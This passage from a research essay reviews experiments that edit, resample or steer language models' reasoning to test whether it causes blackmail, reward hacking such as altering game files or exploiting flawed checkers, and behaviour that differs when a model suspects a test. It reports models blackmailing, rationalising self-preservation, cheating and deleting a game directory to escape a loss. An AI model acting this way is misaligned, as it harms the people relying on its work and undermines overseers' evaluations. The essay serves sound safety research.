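At a blackmail rate of 80%, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.003 to 3.1 points. At a rate of 50%, the shifts are 2.2 and 3.9 points. These figures are only a rough guide because the real outcomes had six categories, but the effect is evidently small. The fall from 80% to 45% in the invented example would be a divergence of about 0.30, at least a hundred times as large as these.

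Because of the squared term, comparing KL values directly can be misleading. The single deletion lowers the rate from 80% to 69.5%, which gives a divergence of about 0.03. That is a tenth of the divergence for the 35-point fall, although the rate falls by nearly a third as much.

The paper and its appendices report 100 rollouts per sentence but not how many remain after the stricter filter, so it is unclear how much data each value is based on. The number could be small. In *Thought Anchors*, the threshold was the median similarity over all pairs of sentences, so half of all pairs counted as similar. If the same holds here, and if similarities were independent, ten unrelated sentences would all pass the filter only about once in a thousand rollouts. Similarities aren't independent, and repeated resampling produces extra rollouts to choose from, but the filter still looks hard to pass.

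Chance alone also produces a positive divergence. Two sets of 100 rollouts from the same 80% rate would have a divergence of about 0.01 on average, and smaller sets would have a larger one. Averaging over many sentences doesn't remove this effect, because KL divergence is never negative. The published values for self-preservation are below 0.01, which suggests that the calculation pooled rollouts from many sentences or that nearly all rollouts ended the same way. The ranking of sentence types therefore deserves more weight than differences in the third decimal place.

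Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are more rationalizations than causes, though they call the result a null finding and don't regard it as definitive. One reason for caution is that the prompt already includes an instruction to analyse "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Resampling a sentence about survival leaves that instruction in place, along with all the emails about the wipe. The result is therefore good evidence that writing the sentence adds little, but much weaker evidence that the model wasn't influenced by concern for survival or for finishing its work.

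The researchers also inserted self-preservation sentences into traces and again found effects near zero. However, the original traces had all ended in blackmail, so the insertions may have had little room to raise the rate.

Two further experiments by Macar and colleagues vary the method in ways that would suit reward hacks. One is the résumé screening mentioned earlier, which used the model Qwen3-8B. The researchers generated 500 traces for each of eight prompts, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters. This gives the average effect of a kind of remark, with less computation per trace than resampling a few traces intensively. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview raised the acceptance rate for one résumé by 7.5 points, while remarks that the candidate was bilingual lowered it for another by 5.9. One could group remarks about weak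 tests in the same way.

The other experiment moved reasoning between prompts. A 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers took 40 traces that adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and placed progressively longer openings of each trace after the same question without the hint. The rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the openings got longer, with no single sentence responsible. If a gap in a checker influences a trace in the same way, deleting any one sentence will have little effect. A researcher could instead move a hacker's reasoning into a task whose tests have no gap, so that the model could not find the gap again by reading the test file.

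### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled replacements

The result can depend on whether the replacement text comes from the model itself. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail, and whistleblowing in a related scenario, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, proposed alternatives, paused or questioned the plan. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model's traces or from the same model's traces in another context. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

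The off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. This difference held at the five most important positions in each trace and at random positions. It also held when an agent with access to the model's token probabilities wrote the off-policy sentences, so making each sentence likely under the model wasn't enough to match the effect of resampling.

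The table shows what happened in the text immediately around each insertion, including in a parallel test on maths problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
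| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as other edits. But it changed its plan only slightly more often, 67% of the time against 62% to 65%, which seems too little to explain the large difference in outcomes. The direction of the change may explain more. In one example, the model responded to the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" with a new plan to exploit the officer's affair. In another, the resampled remark "However, that's speculative" led it to consider writing to the board about strategic risks. Both responses count equally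 as changed plans, and they would also count equally in a test on hacks that recorded only whether the model reacted to an edit.

Macar and colleagues explain the weak off-policy effects by error correction, in which the model treats foreign text as "not me" or "not relevant" and ignores or overwrites it. Poor fit with the surrounding text probably contributes too. An inserted "But I'm not sure" leaves unclear what is in doubt, whereas a sentence written for that spot can respond to the idea just before it.

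Resampled sentences don't always work better than handwritten ones. In maths, the model ignored resampled sentences 32% of the time and handwritten ones only 9%, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Coding hacks share features with both settings, and a thought-editing experiment on such hacks produced a different result for resampling.

### How readily models recover from an edit

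A negated statement may have no lasting effect if the model quickly repairs its trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested for such repair in nine open reasoning models, using 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that every model could solve. They altered each trace at one of five points, from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way through, and sampled eight continuations. The seven types of alteration included a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters, a passage from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated line of thought.

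The models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early edits did more damage, and the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) recovered least well. When given an invented rule about multiplying by nine, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Even after a correct step from another model, a model could write "Wait", then check the step and accept it. Expressions of doubt, which make up about 15% of sentences in ordinary traces, jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

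When another model paraphrased the whole trace so far, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit, and several models' traces became about 60% shorter. The paraphrase had kept the content but removed the hesitations, and the models continued in the more confident style. A researcher who uses another model to smooth over the gap left by a deletion could therefore change how carefully the first model reasons. Conversely, on logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated thought early in the trace raised the recovery rate by 20 points, so a negation that begins "Wait, no" is a stronger edit than its content alone would be.

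Models without such training in reasoning are easier to mislead. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct solutions, for instance by contradicting a fact or reversing a conclusion, then cut the rest and let the model continue. They counted how often the altered step led to a wrong answer:

| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
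| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained specifically for reasoning, followed errors far less often on the two harder sets. Gemma relied on the text more where it was less competent, and it followed the error 64.5% of the time when Jia and Mu altered numbers in difficult arithmetic. Errors carried through in 33.5% of cases after an early edit and 22.5% after a late one; von Recum and colleagues had also found that position mattered. Tasks that invite cheating are often ones a model struggles to do honestly, so a supplied sentence may have more influence on them than on school maths.

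Jia and Mu also tried to separate models that openly corrected the altered step from models that silently ignored it, but the labels depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Among continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share labelled as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89% under four versions of the instructions. Whether the final answer was correct didn't depend on the instructions. For a negated exploit statement, the hack rate is therefore a more reliable measure than a judge's label for how the model handled the edit.

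These recovery rates probably apply better to negated facts than to negated decisions. A model can correct a mistake in a maths solution by returning to the question, and it can correct a negated fact by returning to the test file and seeing that there really are only three inputs. But "I shouldn't just return those answers" contains no error to find. If the model hacks anyway, it has rejected a decision, and studies of planted mistakes provide little evidence of how often that happens.

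How the researcher presents the edit also matters. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit in the final result of a correct calculation and pasted the calculation into the prompt as the model's "previous thought". On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao showed almost no resistance to the altered number, sometimes giving it after working through correct steps. OpenAI's o3-mini resisted completely. The sample is tiny, and a trace quoted in the prompt differs from one the model is still writing. Still, the contrast with the near-complete recovery in the larger study is a reason to edit reward-hacking traces in place rather than quote them in the prompt.

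A model might also notice that someone has edited its reasoning and behave differently as a result. Napa and colleagues tested whether four open models could detect such edits. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. When the prompt warned them that their reasoning might have changed, they did only modestly better, and often missed the removal of the entire second half of a trace. When told that one step was missing or paraphrased, they almost never located the change, but they located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. Deletion therefore seems harder for models to notice than an irrelevant insertion. The doubts that models expressed in the recovery experiments don't contradict this, since a model can question a sentence without suspecting that someone else wrote it.

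Stronger models may detect an edit without mentioning it. If a frontier model doesn't remark on an edit, that is therefore poor evidence that it took the text for its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models by replacing whole earlier replies in a conversation, a larger edit than changing one sentence of reasoning. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished replaced replies from originals with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted.

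## What happened when reasoning about hacks was edited or resampled?

No published study seems to have removed exploit-acknowledging statements from a trained reward hacker's reasoning, kept their content from reappearing, and compared the result with removing neutral sentences. In related experiments, researchers have replaced or regenerated phrases associated with cheating, resampled an agent's actions along with the reasoning behind them, and started a model off with reasoning about an exploit. All of these experiments change something besides the statement, so how much we can learn from them about the statement depends on what else changed.

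### Replacing and regenerating suspicious phrases

The closest attempt is a thought-editing experiment from 2026, in which a program altered a model's trace while the model was still writing it. The program watched for listed phrases. For reward hacking these included "cheat" and references to the expected outputs, such as the file name "expected.json". The researchers compared three methods:

- In targeted substitution, the program cut the trace where a listed phrase appeared, put in a sentence prepared in advance, and let the model continue.
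- In regeneration, it went back to the text before the phrase and had the model write a new continuation, up to ten times, until the phrase was gone.
- In random insertion, it ignored the phrases and added the prepared sentences at random places, on average once per tenth of the trace.

The program could intervene only a set number of times in each rollout, after which the model continued undisturbed. The researchers varied this number in five settings, including reward hacking and blackmail, and measured how often the final output matched the behaviour they wanted.

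Substitution worked best on reward hacking, while random insertion worked best in most of the other settings. Regeneration did little in any of the five settings, even when the program could intervene more often or when the researchers added text to the prompt that encouraged the desired behaviour. The researchers suggest that substitution did well on reward hacking because phrases like "expected.json" predict a hack better than the phrases listed for other settings predict the behaviour there.

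The success of substitution does not show that the hacks depended on the statements it removed. Like negation, substitution also adds a new thought, and the model may simply follow that one. Random insertion gives some idea of how much effect the new text can have, since it leaves the original statements in place. It succeeded in most settings, which suggests that the prepared sentences caused much of substitution's effect. On reward hacking, substitution worked better than random insertion. This could be because it removed the phrase or just because it added the new sentence at the right moment. A fourth method, inserting the prepared sentence immediately after the phrase without cutting anything, could separate these explanations.

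Regeneration is closer to a proper test because it adds no prepared text. But it removed only particular words, and a model can express the same plan without them, so its weak effect doesn't show that the hacks didn't depend on the statements. For example, "I could look up the answers they want" contains neither "cheat" nor "expected.json". Most phrases disappeared after one or two attempts, which is what we'd expect if the model usually rephrased the idea. The researchers think a model already heading towards a behaviour tends to produce new wordings of it.

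The phrase list also matches statements it shouldn't. "That would be cheating, so I'll solve it properly" contains "cheat", and regenerating it could remove a reason not to hack. A reference to "expected.json" could be part of a command that reads the answers, and cutting it would then remove part of the hack itself.

### Why resampling worked in one experiment and not the other

Regeneration did poorly, whereas Macar and colleagues found that resampled sentences reduced blackmail far more than handwritten ones did. I think these results seem to conflict because "resampling" refers to two different procedures. Some of the models and prompts also differed, but I don't think we need those differences to explain the results.

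To discourage blackmail, Macar and colleagues used resampling to add a chosen thought, such as an ethical concern, in the model's own words. Regeneration in the thought-editing experiment only rejected text containing a listed phrase, so the same plan could pass if reworded. When Macar and colleagues used resampling only to remove sentences about self-preservation, they also found little effect, so the two experiments may not disagree about removal.

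Handwritten sentences had almost no effect in Macar and colleagues' experiment but were the most effective edits in the thought-editing experiment. The amount of text may explain part of this difference, since Macar and colleagues tested single insertions while the thought-editing program could intervene repeatedly. The content also differed. A model can answer an inserted doubt and carry on, whereas the prepared sentences in the thought-editing experiment were meant to redirect it. Testing both kinds of sentence, once and repeatedly, on the same traces would show which difference matters.

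### Resampling an agent's actions

The thought-editing methods require access to the reasoning trace, which companies usually hide for their most capable models. Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues resampled whole actions instead in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, a two-week project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. An action is a tool call and its result, together with any reasoning before the call, so researchers can cut a run between actions without access to the hidden reasoning.

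The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a command line and had them play chess or tic-tac-toe against a program. The tic-tac-toe board was six by six, and four in a row won. A win added 10 points, and a draw or loss subtracted one. The models could buy the best next move as a hint, at a price the researchers varied. They could also cheat, for instance by editing the file that stored the board or by calling the hint program directly to avoid the charge. Before the official game, the models read the game's code and lost a practice game, which gave them a chance to find the exploits and showed them that the opponent was strong.

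The option of buying a hint turned out to be important. Without it, the models hacked either almost always or almost never in tic-tac-toe, which would leave little room for an edit to raise or lower the rate. With it, they bought fewer hints and cheated more as the price rose. Kroiz and colleagues therefore used the hint-hack ratio as their measure:

hint-hack ratio = hint rollouts / (hint rollouts + hack rollouts).

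A lower ratio means more hacking relative to buying hints. An action's importance is the average ratio when the model continues from just after the action, minus the average when it continues from just before it. This is similar to deleting a sentence once in a sentence-level test, because the model may repeat the action after the cut.

The researchers resampled four o3 rollouts in tic-tac-toe, generating 20 new continuations at each step. Two of the rollouts had ended in a hack and two in a hint. In both hack rollouts, trying to read the game engine's source code moved o3 most towards hacking. The attempt failed because the researchers had compiled the code, and o3 got only an error message. In the hint rollouts, the important step was going straight to the practice game instead. In one of them, the ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over a few actions.

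Twenty continuations per step give only a rough estimate. If the ratio is near 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference between two steps is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.31,

or 31 points either way. The rise from 0.5 to 0.8 has an interval of roughly 2 to 58 points. Even that is optimistic, because the ratio leaves out rollouts that end in neither a hint nor a hack, and because the researchers were looking for the largest changes among many steps. Narrowing the interval to 10 points would take about 190 continuations per step.

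All four rollouts showed the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing than any one of these intervals would be on its own. Across a larger set of o3 rollouts, attempts to read the engine's code were also associated with hacking. Kroiz and colleagues call their evidence moderate, which seems fair.

It is less clear how the failed attempt affected o3. The attempt returned only an error, so it can't have revealed an exploit. It may have put o3 in the habit of looking for ways around the game, or the error may have made honest play look less promising. The effect may also have come from the reasoning before the action. OpenAI's summary of this reasoning includes the remark "ideally, I want to avoid hints if possible to maximize my score". Kroiz and colleagues suggest that such a remark might lead o3 to inspect the code. Their method can't test this, because resampling the action replaces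 the remark, the tool call and the result together.

GPT-5 showed no comparable pattern. In one hack rollout, the decisive action was to import the hint program directly, and GPT-5 didn't repeat it in any of 20 new attempts. The action had a high importance score mainly because it was rare and was itself the hack. In another rollout, GPT-5 deleted the game's directory to escape a losing position. At one earlier step, none of the 20 continuations ended in either a hint or a hack, so the ratio was undefined. Resampling a single trace picked because it is striking may therefore be misleading. If the hack was rare from that starting point, a new continuation will usually be honest whatever the researcher removes.

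In the same study, both o3 and GPT-5 hacked more after losing the practice game than after winning it. When the researchers only told the models in the prompt that they had lost or won, the difference mostly disappeared for o3 and was smaller for GPT-5. A sentence about an experience may therefore have much less effect than the experience itself, so deleting a remark such as "this opponent is too strong" might change little while the lost game stays in context.

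### GPT-5's remarks about cheating

Kroiz and colleagues also looked at GPT-5's admissions about the exploit. They ran the model 200 times from one point where it had explored the game and lost the practice round, and it hacked in 43 of those rollouts. In the summaries of its reasoning, GPT-5 often described the exploit as questionable and then used it anyway. According to one summary, the idea "feels like cheating, even though the instructions don't directly forbid it". In others, GPT-5 treated the exploit as something the designers may have intended, as though the game were a puzzle.

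A judge labelled whether each summary expressed concern about cheating. The hint-hack ratio was 10.6% lower in rollouts whose summaries expressed concern, which means more hacking, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One possible explanation is that GPT-5's summaries are unlikely to express concern about cheating unless it has already considered a way to cheat. The researchers repeated the comparison using only rollouts whose summaries considered an exploit. In this group, the ratio was 2.9% higher when the summary expressed concern, which also wasn't statistically significant.

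This comparison is better than one between unrelated traces, because every rollout began from the same text. But nobody removed the concerns, so rollouts that included them may also have differed in other ways, such as how seriously GPT-5 considered the exploit, and a yes-or-no label can't adjust for that. A summary may also leave out a concern that appeared in the full reasoning.

The samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. Even if all 200 rollouts had ended in a hint or a hack and half had expressed a concern, the interval for the difference would extend about 11 points either way, and the second comparison used fewer rollouts. Kroiz and colleagues say the result is consistent with no causal effect but that they can't exclude moderate effects in either direction. They make no claims about GPT-5's or o3's motives.

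### Starting the model off with reasoning about an exploit

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an insertion test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model programming problems with flawed checkers. For example, one checker accepted any program containing a certain string, and another let the submission supply its own test cases. Each problem came with a hint with enough information to exploit the flaw. A solution counted as a hack if it passed the flawed checker but failed a secure one.

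The researchers trained the model on examples of hacks and saved checkpoints during training. At the first checkpoint, after one training step, the model hacked in only about 0.03% of attempts. They then supplied the opening words of the model's reasoning and let it write the rest.

The openings came from three sources. The first was a "donor", a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b that the researchers had trained to write hacks without reasoning. When they allowed the donor to reason again, its reasoning usually contained an explicit intention to exploit the checker, often within the first four words. The second source was a donor from another model family, Qwen 3 8B. The third was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote exploit reasoning for each problem on request. The table gives the hack rates at the first checkpoint.

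| Source of the opening | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | 4.1% | 4.1% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor from another family | 3.8% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Claude | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A five-word opening from the related donor raised the hack rate from 0.03% to 4.1%, roughly 140-fold. A hundred-word opening raised it more than 600-fold, although the model still hacked in less than a fifth of attempts. The hint in the prompt already explained the flaw, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main reason the model hacked so rarely without the opening. The opening probably made the model more inclined to use the hint, although a hundred words could also contain some of the planning for the hack.

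These ratios are probably too high. The researchers took donor openings from attempts where the donor had hacked successfully, which favours problems with easily exploited flaws, while the 0.03% covers the test problems generally. They also generated only one to three completions per problem for each length, so the small rates could rest on a handful of hacks. The difference between 0.5% and 0.9% therefore means very little, though the gap between 18.6% and 0.9% is too large to attribute to so few samples.

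The source of the opening evidently affected how often the model hacked, and naturalness alone doesn't explain the effect. EleutherAI measured naturalness by the probability that GPT-OSS-20b would have written the opening itself. For five-word openings, the typical probability per word was about 4% for the related donor, 0.3% for Claude and 0.01% for the Qwen donor. The Qwen openings were the least natural, yet they produced almost as many hacks as the related donor's and several times as many as Claude's. Macar and colleagues likewise found that making a handwritten sentence probable didn't make it effective. So even if inserting a plausible-sounding sentence such as "I could exploit this checker" produces no hacks, the model's own reasoning about exploits may still influence whether it hacks.

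EleutherAI's main purpose was to estimate how often the model would hack without any help, using a method called importance sampling. It counts the hacks that follow the supplied openings but gives each one a weight, according to how likely the model was to write that opening itself:

P(hack) ≈ (1/*m*) × Σ *hᵢ* × *p*(*yᵢ*) / *q*(*yᵢ*).

Here *m* is the number of attempts, *yᵢ* is the opening in attempt *i*, and *hᵢ* is 1 if a hack followed and 0 if not. The model would write the opening with probability *p*, and the donor with probability *q*. If the donor writes an opening once in a hundred attempts and the model writes it once in ten million, a hack that follows it counts as a hundred-thousandth of a hack.

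At the first checkpoint, this gave an estimate of three hacks per billion attempts. The measured rate was about three per ten thousand, some 100,000 times as high. The supplied openings could produce hacks, but they accounted for almost none of the hacks that the model produced unaided. The researchers also searched the reasoning behind early hacks, and most of it contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". This makes it less likely that the unaided hacks began with exploit reasoning in wording that the donor's samples missed. Later in training, when hacks were common, the estimates were within a factor of about six of the measured rates.

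This model learned to hack by imitating examples. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but according to its *Investigating reward hacking*, those models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Reasoning could easily play different roles under the two methods, because training on finished hacks teaches the model to reproduce the code, while reinforcement learning also reinforces the reasoning.

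### Editing activations instead of text

Two studies from late 2026 labelled the relevant passages in the reasoning of models that hack in realistic coding tasks. Both then intervened on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token, but neither deleted or resampled the labelled text.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* used Qwen3.5-27B, which hacked 27% of tasks with faulty tests. One of its methods is close to negation. The researchers collected 108 points where the model had written a sentence committing to a hack, then searched for a change to the activations that made this sentence less likely and short honest alternatives more likely. Adding that change throughout the model's reasoning reduced hacking to 0%. The share of ordinary problems it solved rose from 75% to 82%, so the change hadn't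 just made the model incoherent. Their other method, which applies such a change only when the activations pass a threshold, reduced hacking to 3% or less.

The intervention changed the model's computation as well as its text, so the fall in hacking doesn't establish that the model hacks because it writes the committing sentence. The researchers intervened only during reasoning, but a model writing code can use stored activations from its earlier reasoning as well as the words. The changed activations could therefore have made both the sentence and the hack less likely, without one causing the other. A useful test would be to give the altered reasoning as plain text to an unaltered copy of the model. If that copy also stopped hacking, the text would be enough to explain the fall.

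Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems with an exploitable test runner. Steering the model's activations away from hacking cut its hacking rate from 37.5% to 0%. All the honest answers that had passed the tests still passed, but more responses ended without an answer. Those responses can't contain a hack, so they may account for some of the drop.

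The model's activations also began to resemble those typical of hacking before the first token that the judge labelled as part of a hack. This earlier change could reflect the model openly thinking about the test runner, since the labels cover passages that commit to an exploit and leave out those that merely consider one. The change is therefore weak evidence that the model had decided to hack before saying so.

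Still, Ustaomeroglu and Qu have most of the materials for the missing experiment. Their reward-hacking model is publicly available, they checked 553 of its responses with fixed rules that ignore the reasoning, and a judge marked the passages where the model commits to the hack. A researcher could cut each trace before such a passage, resample, and apply the same rules to the new answers. The model could still learn about the exploit from its instructions, which describe the test runner's weaknesses and tell it not to exploit them.

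Editing the prompt can show whether a hack depends on the loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* trained models on problems whose prompts leaked the answer, and identified hacks by removing the leaked answer or replacing it with a wrong one, which made models that had been copying it fail. It also cut the reasoning short, on the idea that a cheating model needs less reasoning to reach its answer. If the answer stayed the same after an early cut, that would suggest the remarks after the cut, including any admission of the hack, weren't necessary. It wouldn't show whether remarks before the cut had mattered.

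### Training on reasoning about tests

Reasoning can also affect hacking through training, even when the reasoning ends in an honest solution. Researchers showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on simple programming problems that each included one incorrect test. To pass every test, the model had to write special code for the incorrect one, which counted as a hack.

The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and ended up with 146 examples. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of these examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered working around the tests' incorrect expectations but decided to implement the correct logic first.

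Training GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking raised its hack rate on new problems of the same kind, although every solution in the training data was honest. Keeping the instruction in the training prompts lowered the hack rate. The increase therefore came from learning to give this kind of response without the instruction, not from the honest solutions alone.

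The reasoning is the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The model might also have picked up something from the solutions that a reader wouldn't notice, as models sometimes do when they train on text from a copy of themselves. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so an effect confined to copies of the same model can't be the whole explanation. Training on the solutions alone, or on the same solutions with the remarks about tests rewritten, would test the role of the reasoning more directly.

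If training on the remarks did cause the increase in hacking, it could have done so by making the model write more about tests, which then led it to hack. In that case, deleting the remarks from the trained model's traces should lower its hack rate. Training could instead have made the model more concerned with passing tests in general, which would encourage both the remarks and the hacks, so deleting the remarks would change little.

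## What happened when remarks about being tested were removed?

In a 2026 study, researchers ran a much better-controlled deletion experiment on a different kind of remark. While answering a question, reasoning models sometimes write something like "this may be a test", which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, its safety scores will be misleading. The researchers checked whether writing the remark changes what the model does next.

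The experiment tested eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120b and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on four benchmarks of 500 items each. The safety benchmark scored answers to risky requests from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. The alignment benchmark offered a choice between good and bad conduct in situations where the bad conduct would be useful to the model. Another benchmark posed moral dilemmas with utilitarian or rule-based answers. The last presented political statements, on which a model could lean left, lean right or stay noncommittal.

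### Three comparisons and their controls

The simplest comparison involved no editing. The researchers ran each model ten times per prompt, sorted the rollouts by whether the trace contained a remark about being tested, and took the most common answer in each group. This avoids inserting text the model didn't write, but the two groups may have diverged before the remark. Taking the most common answer also hides differences in how often the model gave it. A model that answered safely in 95% of rollouts with the remark and 60% without it would show no change.

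For the second comparison, the researchers inserted a remark about being tested into traces that lacked one, either at the start or about a third of the way through, and had the model continue from there. As a control, they inserted sentences about the model's own thinking that were unrelated to tests. If both insertions had the same effect, the cause would be the interruption rather than the idea of a test.

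The removal experiment is the closest to the test needed for reward hacks. The researchers cut each trace just before the first remark about being tested, then had the model rewrite the rest until it contained no such remark, up to 20 times. For the control, they kept the remark and resampled from just after it. Both versions share the text before the remark and have a newly sampled ending, so neither the cut nor random variation from resampling can explain a consistent difference between them. Comparing the cleaned rollouts with the original traces would have been a much weaker test, because each original trace is a single sample.

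This is nearly the same as measure *D* from earlier, because one version contains the remark and the other omits it throughout. But the researchers filtered only the cleaned continuations, so their results could have the same selection bias as Macar and colleagues' stricter measure.

### Small effects, with two exceptions

The researchers report their results as Cohen's ω, which measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. In its standard form,

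ω = √( Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)² / *qᵢ* ).

Here *qᵢ* is the share of answers in category *i* without the remark, and *pᵢ* is the share with it. By convention, an effect of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. In the invented example, the effect size for the difference between 80% and 45% would be about 0.70.

| Comparison | Effect, averaged over models |
|---|---|
| Natural rollouts with and without the remark | At most 3.7 points (ω up to 0.31), mainly on safety |
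| Removal | ω up to 0.12 |
| Insertion a third of the way through | ω up to 0.06 |
| Insertion at the very start | Larger; 11.3 points towards noncommittal political answers (ω = 0.27) |

For an evenly split yes-or-no answer, an ω of 0.12 means a shift of six percentage points. That conversion is rough because the researchers seem to have used a variant of the formula. They report an ω of 0.41 for a shift of 26.1 points, but the standard formula gives at least 0.52 for a shift that large. Under a common version for two samples of equal size, 0.12 would mean 12 points. A "small" effect here could therefore still be large enough to matter to someone studying hacks.

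ω also gives a lot of weight to rare answers, since it divides by *qᵢ*. A rise from 1.5% to 5.2% is only 3.7 points but has an ω of 0.30. This probably explains the high value for natural rollouts on the safety benchmark, where harmful answers were uncommon.

Two models departed from the average. Qwen3-32B produced most of the effect on safety, where every other model stayed below 0.08. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points to the left on political statements, whereas the other models that moved became more noncommittal. That shift contributes only 3.3 points to an average over eight equally weighted models, and shifts in different directions can cancel. On the alignment benchmark, results were flat for every model in every comparison.

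### Had the models already settled on an answer?

The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early and remark on the test afterwards, so the remark reflects the answer instead of causing it. Their main evidence comes from the political benchmark, where a remark at the start moved answers by 11.3 points but one a third of the way through had an ω of only 0.01.

Early commitment would produce this pattern, but so would a poor fit between the inserted sentence and the text around it. The researchers used a small set of stock sentences for all four benchmarks. A stock sentence at the start of a trace has no earlier text to clash with, but the model may ignore one inserted later. Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences may have had little effect on blackmail for the same reason.

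The removal experiment doesn't have this problem, because the model wrote all the text. It is good evidence that the remark adds little on these benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the answer was already settled. If a model refuses a request in 60% of continuations from just before the remark and 60% from just after it, the remark has made no difference, but the outcome is still open at both points. Showing that a model has committed to an answer by a given point would require nearly all continuations from that point to end the same way.

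A prompt that looks like a test could make the model more cautious in its answer and more likely to remark that it is being tested, without either causing the other.

The models also kept returning to the idea, and most needed several attempts to produce a trace without the remark. They often reached the limit of 20 attempts, which implies that some remarks were very persistent. Twenty attempts would all fail 36% of the time if 5% of continuations from a given point were free of the remark, but only about three times in 10,000 if a third were. Since a trace that reaches the limit yields no clean continuation, the removal results mainly describe remarks that were easier to remove, although the most persistent ones may matter most.

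Persistence also suggests that the model still suspects a test after the words are gone, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompt hasn't changed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that this can happen in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained coding models to use type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no remark about being tested. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. Because the models were deliberately trained to have this habit, the result doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

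How often a model mentions being tested can also be a poor guide to how often it would recognise a test if asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, and the older Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

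Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the effect of removing remarks about testing from the other effects of their intervention. They suppressed the remarks in the model QwQ-32B by altering its internal activity, and the model then refused fewer harmful requests. They attribute only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals to the missing text, with intervals that include zero, which agrees with the eight-model study. However, the total drop includes rollouts that never contained a remark, so the text could still have mattered where it did appear.

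### Benchmarks with little room for change

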